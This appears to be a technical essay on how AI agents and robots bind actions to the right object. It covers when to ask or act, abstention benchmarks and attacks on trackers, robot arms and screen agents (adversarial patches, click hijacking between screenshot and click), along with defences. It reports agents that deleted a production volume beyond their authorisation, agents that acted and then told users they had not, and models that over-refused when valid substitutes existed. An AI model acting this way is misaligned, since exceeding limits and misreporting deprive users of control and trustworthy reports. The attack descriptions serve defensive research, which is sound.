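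### When to ask

Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the right referent, *c* the cost of asking, and *L* the cost of acting on the wrong object. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. If the user always answers correctly, asking costs *c*. The agent should therefore act without asking only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose fetching the wrong cup is three times as bad as asking a question, because the robot has to go back. The threshold is then 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. In the earlier example, the pointing gesture alone gave cup A a probability of 0.53, so the robot should ask. After the person said "blue", the probability rose to 0.91, so the robot should fetch the cup. If deleting the wrong volume is 100 times as bad as asking a question, the threshold is 0.99, and a probability of 0.91 is too low to delete without asking.

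The probability has to account for the chance that the referent is missing. Suppose the robot gives cup A a probability of 0.91, assuming the person meant one of the two cups on the table, but there is a 30% chance that someone has taken the intended cup away. The probability that A is the right cup is then 0.7 × 0.91, or about 0.64, which is below the threshold. An agent that compares only the objects it can find will miss this. Looking again or searching a second namespace often takes less effort than asking a question, and should come first.

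Several small risks can together justify a single question. If an agent is 99.5% sure of each of three volumes, deleting any one of them has an expected loss of 0.5*c*, so it needn't ask about that volume alone. The expected loss rises to 1.5*c* if it deletes all three, so one question covering them all is worthwhile.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If an agent reports 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time, each deletion has an expected cost of 10*c*, and it never asks. The rule also assumes a user who answers correctly. Suppose the agent asks "shall I delete this one?" and the user catches only a share *q* of the wrong targets. The threshold becomes

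$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{qL}$$

If the user catches half of the wrong volumes, the threshold for the deletion falls from 0.99 to 0.98. If the user approves everything without reading, *q* is zero and asking has no value. Acting is still just as dangerous, so the agent may have to leave the task undone. Stopping is the best choice whenever its expected loss is lower than that of both asking and acting.

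The probability threshold applies only to actions that the user has authorised, and the user at PocketOS had not authorised what the agent did.

### How often models act anyway

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs that plan a robot's actions abstain when they should, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The test used 1,250 images from five robotics datasets. A VLM listed the objects in each image, and fixed rules turned these lists into 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. If an image contained two red bowls, for example, the instruction might be "pick up the red bowl". Other instructions named an absent object, contradicted themselves or required a sense the robot lacked. The model being tested received the image and the instruction and described what it would do. A second model judged whether the response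 was a plan to act or an abstention.

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, abstained on 16.5%. The average abstention rate across the six models was 41.3% when the object was missing, but only 2.6% when several objects fit. GPT-5.4 did not abstain on any of the 420 ambiguous instructions.

The 2.6% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the benchmark counts it as a failure whenever the system picks one of several objects that fit. Someone who asks for "the red bowl" when there are two may be happy with either (the kind reading), in which case picking one up is no mistake. This excuse applies less when the requested object is missing.

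Yeke and colleagues also had a model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily among possible targets. In 430 cases it invented a target, such as a red card beside a box when there was no card. In 90 it substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple when it could not identify a real one. In 287 it planned to search for the object and then carry on. Searching is often the right first step for a robot that can move its camera, provided it stops if it finds nothing.

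More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Prompting had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 when to abstain and gave it examples, its abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. However, every task in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The higher rate therefore doesn't show whether the new prompt also made the model refuse ordinary requests.

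*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing tasks in pairs. Each of its 263 pairs has one task that an agent should complete and one that it should not, and the two differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, such as a missing detail. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The tasks run in 42 simulated software environments, and scoring covers both what the agent did and what it told the user.

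The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and held back on 59.1% of those they should not. A model that had completed the first task in a pair was no more likely to hold back on the second and, if anything, slightly less likely.

The hardest group of tasks involved conflicting evidence, and models averaged only 28% on these pairs. In one, the user asks for a briefing based on a file that should be the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the official register lists 2025. The agent therefore has reason to doubt that this is the right document, even though the file has the right name.

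By the threshold rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. On tasks they should have declined, the models in *AGENTABSTAIN* refused 63% of the time when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email, and 62% when it only required a report. This suggests that the models don't adjust their caution much to the stakes, though the comparison is rough because a false report can also do harm.

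Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent carried out the action and then told the user that it had not. In another 17.8%, it did no harm but never clearly refused or asked, so the user didn't learn what was wrong. The study's models all date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

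### When a substitute is acceptable

Refusing every substitute would be a mistake too. If a link to a journal article no longer works, the same article from a university archive is just as good. *AgentHeal*, in which Liu and colleagues made linked documents and data pages unreachable, divides the possible replacements into three groups:

- An exact copy is the same version of the same work, such as an archived snapshot of a deleted page.
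- Another version is the same work in a different state, such as a preprint of a published article. Its figures may differ.
- A lookalike has a similar title, author or topic, but is a different work or has no verifiable origin.

If an exact copy is available, the agent must use it, even when other search results rank higher. If only another version is available, the agent may use it but must tell the user. If only lookalikes are available, the agent must decline, or ask the user for help when only the user can remove the obstacle, for example by logging in.

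These rules apply to tasks that need information, where an exact copy works as well as the original, but not to tasks that change the object. For example, deleting an exact copy of a volume leaves the original in place and may destroy the only backup. The table extends the rules to two other tasks.

| Available instead | Read a report | Fetch a cup | Delete a volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Use it. | Fetch it if the person wants any cup of that design, but not if they want this very cup. | Leave it alone. |
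| Another version | Use it and say which version it is. | Describe the difference and ask. | Leave it alone. |
| Lookalike | Decline and explain. | Report that the cup is missing. | Leave it alone. |
| Nothing | Decline and explain. | Report that the cup is missing. | Report that the volume is missing. |

*AgentHeal* has 855 tasks, including 225 requests that each appear in three forms. In the first, the original page works. In the second, it doesn't, but the agent can find a copy or another version. In the third, the agent can find only lookalikes or nothing at all. Each source contains a different answer unless it is an exact copy, so the agent's answer shows which source it relied on. An ordinary search brings up mostly lookalikes, while the legitimate replacements are in places such as web archives.

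On simulated websites, success across 13 models fell from 89.4% when the page worked to 43.7% when it didn't, and the models failed in opposite ways.

| | Found a legitimate replacement (%) | Correctly declined when none existed (%) | Overall success with blocked pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.6 | 88.0 | 56.9 |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 42.7 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.0 | 68.4 | 57.8 |
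| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with added guidance | 62.7 | 82.7 | 70.7 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 was cautious and often gave up when a good copy existed. MiniMax-3.1-Flash found more replacements but rarely declined when it should have. The guidance in the last row, which gave rules about access and a checklist to go through before answering, made the model better both at finding replacements and at declining when it should. The model had therefore become better at telling when to substitute and when to decline, not just more cautious. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* could not have distinguished between the two.

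The simulated websites are designed to contain many lookalikes. On 180 recorded cases from real websites, average success was 63.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 86.2%. Copies were often easier to find in the recorded cases, because searching for the exact title was sometimes enough.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks before every step leaves the user with most of the work. It also teaches the user to approve without reading, which lowers *q* and makes the important questions less useful. In one evaluation, OpenAI classes a request for confirmation as a way of avoiding the task if the agent could already act and neither a policy nor an ambiguity required a question. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether training penalises such requests. A developer who penalised requests for confirmation would have to exempt those prompted by real ambiguity, or the agent would learn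 to guess.

The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 or higher on asking for confirmation before payments and important messages while operating a computer. Those tests measure whether a model follows a confirmation policy, not whether it notices that a name matches nothing, which was the problem with the virtual machines. A rule such as "always confirm payments" depends only on the type of action, so a model following it asks many needless questions when the target is clear and none when an unlisted action has an uncertain target.

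### Making mistakes cheaper and questions more useful

A developer can reduce the number of questions by making actions reversible, because this lowers *L*. Suppose that losing a volume for good costs 100*c* and restoring it costs 2*c*. If someone notices nine out of ten wrong deletions in time, the average cost of a wrong deletion is

$$0.1 \times 100c + 0.9 \times 2c = 11.8c$$

The threshold for acting without a question then falls from 0.99 to about 0.92.

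When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and has also delayed the deletion of backups. A deletion that can be undone can still do harm until the data is restored. Crane writes that before Railway recovered the data, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

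Narrow permissions limit the damage from both kinds of error. If the agent's token had worked only in staging, neither a mistake about the volume nor a decision to exceed the task could have affected production. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted in this way. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but its website didn't make the choice obvious. The Australian Computer Society reports that some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, to which he answered that the agent had found the token itself.

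When the agent does ask, the question should show the object it has found. "Delete the three virtual machines?" repeats the user's request, so the user would say yes. It would be better to ask, "I can't find machines 1, 2 and 3 in this namespace. I found 5, 6 and 7, and machine 6 has unsaved work. Should I look elsewhere?" If both cups on the table are blue, the robot should point at one, as Tellex's robot did, or show a photograph of it.

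For a deletion, useful details include who owns the volume, which services use it and when it last changed. The hosting service should supply these from its own records. The PocketOS agent mistook the volume for a staging volume, and it might have described it that way if it had written the question itself. Crane proposes requiring a person to type the volume's name, or to approve the deletion by text message or email, so that an agent can't complete the step alone. Typing the name helps only if the person can tell from it what the volume is for.

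An agent should look up every object in a task before changing any of them, so that it discovers a missing machine while the others are still intact. This would have prevented the cancelled flights in *AGENTABSTAIN*, because the agents would have checked the rebooking before cancelling. The user's approval should apply to the exact ID shown, because a name can come to refer to a different object between the check and the action.

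## Deliberate swaps and fakes

An attacker can deliberately cause failures that also happen without one, such as a tracker drifting between touching cups or an agent substituting one machine for another. Error rates measured on ordinary objects don't predict how often an attacker will succeed. Suppose a recogniser accepts a wrong cup 1% of the time. An attacker who tests 69 wrong cups against a copy of the recogniser has an even chance of finding one that it accepts, and can then use that cup every time.

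Attacks differ in which part of the link they break.

| What the attacker changes | With a cup | With a program that acts for a user |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Puts a twin with the same sticker in its place | Writes new contents into the file |
| What the name or location leads to | Moves the label "Anna's cup" to another cup | Makes a path lead to another file, or puts another button where the agent will click |
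| What the tracker follows | Shows the camera a pattern that draws the tracker away | Imitates the document the agent is editing, so that it continues in the copy |
| What the policy does | Places a printed pattern that makes the arm take another cup | Hides instructions in a web page that give the agent a different task |

### Pulling a tracker off its target

Camera drones that follow a person usually try to keep the box around that person the same size in the image. If the box shrinks, the control software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with a printed umbrella. When the person being followed opened it towards the drone, the tracker's box shrank onto a small part of the pattern. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box shrinks to half the person's height,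 a drone that started 12 m away has to fly in to 6 m to restore the box to its original size.

The researchers made ten flights with each of three commercial drones. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 m and came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in six flights. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 normally follow from about 2 m, and they came within half a metre, close enough to crash, in six and eight flights. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, whose tracking software the researchers could not inspect. (The attacker here may be the victim of a stalker, as the paper points out.)

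The link never moved to a different person in these flights. The box stayed on the umbrella the right person was holding, but it covered too small an area. A check on whether the drone is still following the right person could therefore pass while the drone flies into the umbrella.

Another attack uses distractors already in the scene. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the pixels of a video to make SAM 2.1 lose its target. They looked for distractors partly in the candidate masks that the tracker rejects, the same masks that DAM4SAM uses as a warning of trouble. The table shows the share of frames in which the target was visible but the tracker followed something else or reported it absent. Quality runs from 0 to 1.

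| Frames altered | Quality | Followed something else (%) | Reported the target absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Every frame | 0.420 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| First frame only | 0.076 | 9.3 | 65.7 |

Altering only the first frame did more damage than altering every frame, even though the changes were half as large. SAM 2 keeps the first frame in memory, which normally protects it against drift, but it keeps that frame even when it is corrupted. In most of the resulting failures, the tracker reported no target. A robot can respond by stopping, which is safer than following the wrong cup.

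DAM4SAM, SAMURAI and two other trackers built on SAM 2.1 have different rules for what to keep in memory. Gebremedhin and colleagues designed changes to video frames using one of these trackers, then tested them on another. Quality still fell to between 0.08 and 0.19 with one altered frame, and to between 0.45 and 0.64 with all frames altered. DAM4SAM was the most resistant but still lost most of its accuracy when the first frame was altered. The likely reason is that all these trackers use the same network to process images, so better memory rules take effect too late to help. Two existing defences together raised quality only from 0.420 to 0.532. However, the attacker must control the video itself, which is harder than finding a place to put up a poster.

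### Redirecting a robot arm under the same instruction

A printed patch on a wall can also make a robot arm controlled by a VLA pick up the wrong object. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a real arm to pick up a toy bee. Without the patch, it did so in all 15 trials. With the patch in view and the same instruction, it picked up a watch in 8 of 15. An earlier type of patch had this effect in 4.

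These are pure binding errors, since the arm grasped the watch competently. The log of such a run would contain the correct instruction and a successful grasp.

In simulation, patches redirected five VLAs in 51% of attempts on average, in object layouts that the researchers had not used to design the patches. The rate ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the model. Rewording the instruction sometimes weakened the attack. On the InstructVLA model, it lowered a patch's success rate from 73% to 20%. But when the attacker could alter the whole camera image, rewording lowered the average success rate across the five other models only from 85% to 81%, so users can't rely on rewording as a defense.

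Ye and colleagues had full access to each model they attacked, and patches made for one version of InstructVLA redirected another version at most 12% of the time. That makes the attack less of a threat to robots with private models, but it is less reassuring for robots that run a public model with some extra training. In *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), patches made for one version of the public model MolmoAct redirected that version 48% of the time and a differently trained version 18% of the time.

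*TRAP* concerns VLAs that produce intermediate reasoning before they move, such as a box around the object to grasp. It first tested giving each model the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction. MolmoAct did the two tasks about equally often (13% and 16%) and usually completed neither. In GraspVLA, then, the box largely functions as the binding, so anyone who controls the box can direct the arm.

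Huang and colleagues then told a real GraspVLA robot to pick up a carrot, with a printed pattern lying on the table. In 13 of 15 trials the model's reasoning switched to a knife for at least one step, but the arm grasped the knife in only 5. The model produces new reasoning as new images arrive, so the attack probably has to succeed many times in a row. When the pattern was used as a tablecloth under the objects, the robot picked up the knife in 17 to 19 of 50 trials, depending on the pattern's design.

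Some patches make the arm fail without directing it to another object. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, designed a patch that draws the movement tokens' attention away from the target and onto itself. With the patch in view, the vision-language-action model OpenVLA failed every simulated task. The researchers then retrained the part of the model that processes images, so that attention stayed where it would have been without the patch. The failure rate fell to 28.6% on average, and on a real arm the success rate rose from 23% to 65%. The retrained model runs as fast as before, but it still fails too often under attack to be secure.

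### The gap between the screenshot and the click

An attacker who targets a software agent often doesn't need to fool its model at all. Most agents that operate a computer take a screenshot, choose an action and then carry it out. If the screen changes in between, the agent acts on a screen that no longer exists. Security researchers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured it on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average of 6.5 seconds, with a range from 3.2 to 13.2. An attack on an average action would go like this:

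| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent takes a screenshot that shows a "Place Order" button. |
| 0 to 6.5 s | The model examines the screenshot and chooses a point to click. |
| 1 s | The attacker puts something else at that point. |
| 6.5 s | The agent clicks, and the attacker's element receives the click. |

The model reads the screenshot correctly and chooses the right point, so a better model would make the same mistake unless it were also much faster. Xu tried several versions of the attack, all of which assume the attacker already has a program running on the user's desktop. The table shows how often the attack redirected the action.

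| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3.6-plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window appears over the whole screen | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100 | 58 | 0 |
| An invisible layer appears over the web page | 100 | 91 | 100 |

Qwen's rate was 0% because it clicked a few pixels below the attacker's window, which Xu had positioned for Claude. An attacker could move the window, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is safe. In the attacks on the button, Claude consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

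Web pages can cause the same failure without any malice. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the place an agent was about to click. They define the failure with a function Bind(*a*, *s*), which gives the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is the state when the agent looks and *s<sub>u</sub>* the state when it acts, the action goes wrong when

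$$\text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Ten open-source browser agents were tested on 14 cases, five of them on real websites. Seven agents failed every case. The other three select page elements by an identifier instead of clicking at coordinates, and they passed all five cases in which the layout changed. If the element was gone, their action usually failed instead of landing on something else.

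All ten agents failed the remaining nine cases, in which a value changed or a time limit ran out. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. The agent clicked the right button for the right ticket, so a more secure link to the object would not have prevented the failure, which came from the change in price.

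These weaknesses are still common. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (November 2026), most agents of this kind do not revise an unfinished decision when the screen changes.

### Names, handles and the confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority on an object that someone else had chosen.

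An agent that works on a user's computer is in a similar position. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) notes that such an agent acts with the user's privileges, and that nothing in the result shows that the agent acted. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) extends Hardy's idea to clicks on a screen. A click activates whatever is at the chosen point, so anyone who can change what is there can use the agent's authority. The paper lists timing as one cause of wrong clicks, but considers ordinary misreading of the screen the most common cause.

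Hardy proposed fixing this by replacing names with capabilities. A capability is a handle that identifies one object and carries permission to use it. A program can't make one up and has to receive it from the system or from another program that holds it. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler one for the billing file, and the attack would have failed because the user didn't have it.

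If a program checks a file by its path and then uses the path again to change it, an attacker can redirect the path in between, as Jiang and colleagues explain. The program can avoid this by opening the file first and using the handle it gets from the operating system for both the check and the change. Unlike a name, a handle can't come to refer to another object, so renaming the file or redirecting the path afterward doesn't affect which file the program changes. In terms of the two utility functions, a path that the program looks up again is a description *D(w)*, whereas the handle stands for the fixed referent *r*.

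A permanent ID, such as the ID of a storage volume, provides only half of this protection. It keeps identifying the same volume, but anyone can type it. At PocketOS, the token the agent found granted permission without specifying a volume, so the agent could use it with any ID it chose.

Handles have limits too. A handle doesn't help if the agent opened the wrong file, and another program may still be able to rewrite the contents of the right one. Some operations also require a name. On Linux, a program can read and write through a handle but has to delete a file by its path, so a different file could be swapped in at that path before the deletion, which is the hardest of the three actions to undo.

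### Checking again at the moment of action

The easiest defence is to check the target again just before acting. The check in *Atomicity for Agents* records changes to the page while the model is deciding and cancels the action if any could matter. When the researchers added it to one of the agents that had failed every case, none of the 14 attacks succeeded in ten runs each. Warning the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference.

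The check takes less than 0.05 seconds and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. If the model takes ten seconds to decide, an attacker who picks a moment at random has about a 1.3% chance of hitting that gap. An earlier change sets off an alert, so the attacker can't keep trying unnoticed. The main drawback is needless interruptions, since an advertisement that refreshes can also cancel the action.

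Xu's version compares the area around the click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their state at the time of the screenshot. It stopped all 180 attacks that left a visible trace, with no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs. But it can't detect a swap that changes nothing it measures. When attacks used the invisible layer, it stopped only one in 45, and only because the browser happened to redraw something.

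Defenses have so far helped less with agents that work through other tools. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the combination of reworded prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls reduced flaws of this type only from 12% to 8% of runs.

The agent also needs a rule for when the check fails. The system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) looks up the target again immediately before acting and rejects the action if the target is missing, ambiguous or replaced. It never redirects the action to an element with a similar name, so it can't silently substitute another target at this step.

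### Combining independent evidence

A second source of evidence helps if the attacker can't fool both sources with the same trick. Suppose an attack gets past a camera check 50% of the time and a depth sensor 10% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both 5% of the time. If both checks instead used the same camera image, the attack could get past both up to 10% of the time, because every attempt that fools the stricter check might also fool the other.

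Xie and colleagues tested three defences that look for inconsistencies in a tracker's output, using information from the same drone. The first examines how the box moves and changes shape. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the original umbrella patterns, but in only 2.8% after the researchers adapted the patterns to avoid it. The second also examines the person's posture, and its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, so it could no longer distinguish an attack from normal umbrella use. The third monitors the drone's own motion, and in a simulated flight it missed the attack at every setting.

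A sensor that measures distance directly should do better against this attack, because the size of the box doesn't affect its measurement. But the sensor adds weight and cost, and an attacker can target it too.

For a screen agent, the two sources can be the pixels and the underlying structure of the page. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested agents on pages where these disagreed. Telling the model to trust the pixels barely helped. Checking that the two matched reduced both hijacked actions and ordinary errors. A stricter rule eliminated one type of hijack, but blocked 59% to 77% of the actions in which the sources conflicted.

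Another defense checks the robot's reasoning against the user's instruction. Huang and colleagues used a separate detector to find the named object and compared the detector's bounding box with GraspVLA's. This check rejected 92.5% of attacks in about a fifth of a second, but it also rejected 13% of normal runs. An attacker could defeat the check with a pattern that also fools the detector, or with a patch that moves the arm without changing the reasoning.

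No combination of sensors helps against an exact twin if all of them measure features of the design.

### Tags that are hard to copy

A tag gives the object a feature that its twin lacks. A printed code is cheap, but anyone with a camera and a printer can copy it. A cryptographic tag contains a secret key. When the robot sends it a random number, the tag uses the key to calculate a reply. The number is different each time, so a recording of an earlier reply will not work.

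The robot needs a reader and a safe way to verify the replies, and a cup's tag has to survive the dishwasher.

The reply proves that the tag is nearby, but not that it is on the right cup. If someone moves the tag from the blue cup to the green one, the robot will fetch the green one, even though the cryptographic check succeeds. An attacker can also leave the tag where it is and relay its messages by radio, so that it seems to be somewhere else. A tag is harder to move to another cup if it is built into the base or breaks when removed. The robot can also compare the cup with the photographs it took when the person pointed, so that an attacker who moves the tag also has to find a lookalike cup.

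Digital signatures have a similar weakness. A valid signature on a file shows that the key holder signed those contents, but an attacker can replace the file with an older version whose signature is still valid. The agent also has to check the version.

### Making the check and the action one step

The strongest defence against a swap is an atomic operation, which checks the target and acts on it in one step, so nothing can change in between. Instead of looking up a volume and then deleting it, the agent would send a single request to delete the volume with a particular ID, provided that it still belongs to staging and nobody has changed it since 10:02. If either condition fails, the hosting service refuses the request.

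Only the service that controls the object can offer such an operation, and browsers currently have no general equivalent for clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose two. An agent could submit a click with a condition, such as that the button's identity and position haven't changed, and the browser would click only if that were true. Or the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the button. On a page that changes often, the browser would refuse more clicks, and the agent would have to look again after each refusal.

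An atomic operation enforces only the condition it receives. If the agent has bound its task to the wrong volume, the service will delete that volume, even with no gap between the check and the deletion. A condition on the button's identity also does not restrict what a dishonest website does after the click.

A robot can't check a cup's identity and grasp it in one atomic operation, so someone can swap the cup between the robot's last look and the grasp. Once the gripper has closed, someone would have to pull the cup out to swap it, and the robot can detect that force. The robot should therefore read the tag or look for the chip in the rim again after it has picked the cup up, and before it does anything it can't undo.

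## Training an agent to hold on to the right object

Training can teach an agent to follow the referent only if nothing else predicts the right movement equally well. In the demonstrations used to train π0.5, an object's usual place predicted the movement just as well as the object did. To prevent this, a developer has to vary the object's place, the scene, the order in which objects come into view and every other cue, until only the referent predicts the right movement in every example.

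### Two objects, two places and two requests

Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations with a blue cup and a green cup, one on the left and one on the right. The cups can be arranged in two ways, and the robot can be asked to go to either one, which gives four combinations. The table shows where the robot should go in each case, and where it would go if it had learned any of three shortcuts from demonstrations in which the blue cup was usually on the left.

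| | Arrangement | Request | Named cup | Named cup's usual place | Always left | Always the blue cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue left, green right | Blue | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 | Blue left, green right | Green | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| 3 | Green left, blue right | Blue | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| 4 | Green left, blue right | Green | Left | Right | Left | Right |

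All the rules fit combination 1, so a robot that sees only this combination could learn any of them. Combination 2 eliminates the rules in the last two columns, but going to the named cup's usual place still works. Only combinations 3 and 4, in which the cups have changed places, distinguish "go to the object" from "go to the place".

Any three of the four combinations rule out every rule that uses the request alone or the arrangement alone. With all four in equal numbers, a robot that uses only one of these cues is right half the time. In terms of conditional entropy, if *m* is the correct movement, ℓ the request and *s* the arrangement, then

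$$H(m \mid \ell) = H(m \mid s) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad H(m \mid \ell, s) = 0$$

The usual datasets lack most of these combinations. According to *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), people often record demonstrations for only a few of the tasks that a scene allows, which covers combination 1 and sometimes 2. Combinations 3 and 4 are missing whenever each object has a usual place, as in LIBERO.

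Real scenes contain many more cues. In the demonstrations, the referent may always be the nearest object, the first one the camera sees, or the only blue one. If Anna's cup is always the only blue cup, a robot told to fetch "Anna's cup" may learn to fetch anything blue, so some scenes need a second blue cup that belongs to someone else. A developer doesn't have to record all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no cues. If each cue varies at random in 20 arrangements of two objects, the chance that a particular cue points to the referent every time is about one in a million.

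### Filling in the missing demonstrations

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes a way to get more from existing recordings of robot arms by building counterfactual pairs, which keep the camera image but change the instruction. There is no recorded movement to copy for the new task in that scene, so the method trains the model's response using other demonstrations of the required skill, such as grasping the green cup. *CAST* (2025) also found that counterfactual labels improve instruction following, based on 645 navigation trials and 120 manipulation trials with real robots.

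Changing the instruction turns combination 1 into combination 2. This discourages the robot from inferring the task from the scene, but the cups are still in their usual places, so the robot can learn to go to the place that matches the name. Someone has to move the cups as well, on a real table or in a simulator. (Guidance at run time needs no new demonstrations, but it can only amplify information that the model already has.)

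For an agent that edits files, all four combinations are easy to produce. A script can swap two settings files between two folders in a test environment and ask for each file in turn.

### Following one person among others

A robot that follows a walking person can't rely on a fixed place, but other cues can still stand in for the person's identity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TrackVLA*, introduced a widely used benchmark for this task, EVT-Bench. It has 25,986 episodes in simulated indoor scenes, with 100 computer-generated people. The test episodes use people and scenes that don't appear in training. There are three tasks:

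- In single-target tracking, the instruction is simple, such as "follow the person".
- In distracted tracking, other people cross the target's path, and the instruction describes the target, for example as a light-skinned man in a black suit with a white belt.
- In ambiguity tracking, the distractors look identical to the target, and the instruction is "follow the first person you see".

The robot succeeds if it is facing the target from 1 to 3 metres away when the episode ends. A collision with the target ends the episode early.

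In EVT-Bench, the robot always starts near the target, turned at most 30 degrees away from it. Following whoever is in front at the start may therefore often work even in the distracted task, where the robot is supposed to use the description to identify the target.

*UESF-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this cue by starting the target out of view, so the robot has to find the person first. Their best model succeeded in 35% of episodes when only the target was present and in 20% when there were two to seven other people. Since it failed most episodes even with nobody to confuse with the target, much of the difficulty must come from searching and from switching to following.

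### What four training recipes add

TrackVLA learns to copy the paths of an expert program that follows the target in the simulator. Wang and colleagues mixed 855,000 of these tracking examples with the same number of questions about images and videos, many of them about people pasted onto random backgrounds. They then tested whether the model could tell which of two new people fitted a description, a test where guessing would score 50%. The model was right 62.3% of the time after training on the tracking examples alone, and 80.7% with the questions added. It scored only 67.4% when the questions used plain white backgrounds instead of random ones, so breaking the link between people and their surroundings mattered a good deal. The test images came from the same collection as the people in the questions, which favours the mixed training.

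*ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes choosing the person a separate step. A detector draws a numbered box around each pedestrian. The model picks one number, or an option meaning the target is not in view, and then plans a path based on that choice. It also keeps the boxes it chose in earlier frames in memory. During training, the researchers sometimes put a wrong person's box into this memory to teach the model to cope with its own past mistakes.

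They measured the effect of each part on distracted tracking:

| Version of ReferTrack | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No choice of box and no memory of boxes | 55.7 |
| Choice of box, no memory | 70.4 |
| Full system | 73.3 |
| True boxes supplied by the simulator | 81.5 |
| Expert program with full access to the simulator | 85.1 |

Choosing a box accounts for most of the improvement. Using true boxes would close about 8 points of the remaining 12-point gap between the full system and the expert, so identifying the person is still a bigger problem than planning the path.

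In *VLX-Go*, Lee, Ying and Zhao (2026) tested the idea that a model should learn to connect images with language before it learns to move. They first trained the part that translates image features for the language model, then trained that part and the language model together on questions about images, and finally added 19,532 expert tracking episodes. Success on distracted tracking was 55.8%, compared with 41.5% for their earlier model, but success on ambiguity tracking hardly changed. They did not test the stages separately, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

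Lee and colleagues then let the model control the robot and recorded what the expert would have done at each moment. This raised success on distracted tracking to 58.2%, but only after they removed some of the expert's directions. The expert always has the target's location, so it gives confident directions towards a person the camera can't see. Training on those directions taught the model to speed up without visual evidence, and collisions rose sharply. The researchers kept the directions only when the target was clearly in view, when the robot was too close, or for up to two seconds after the robot lost the target.

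In *DobotTrack*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept everything in one model but also trained it to outline the target and draw a box around it. This raised success on distracted tracking from 55.9% to 63.7%. The model compresses each past frame to a sixteenth of its size to save computing time, so they also used its earlier boxes to preserve details of the target in memory. In a separate comparison, this second change raised success from 55.3% to 67.6% and more than halved the collision rate. Adding about ten hours of recordings from a real robot brought the complete system's success rate to 72.5%.

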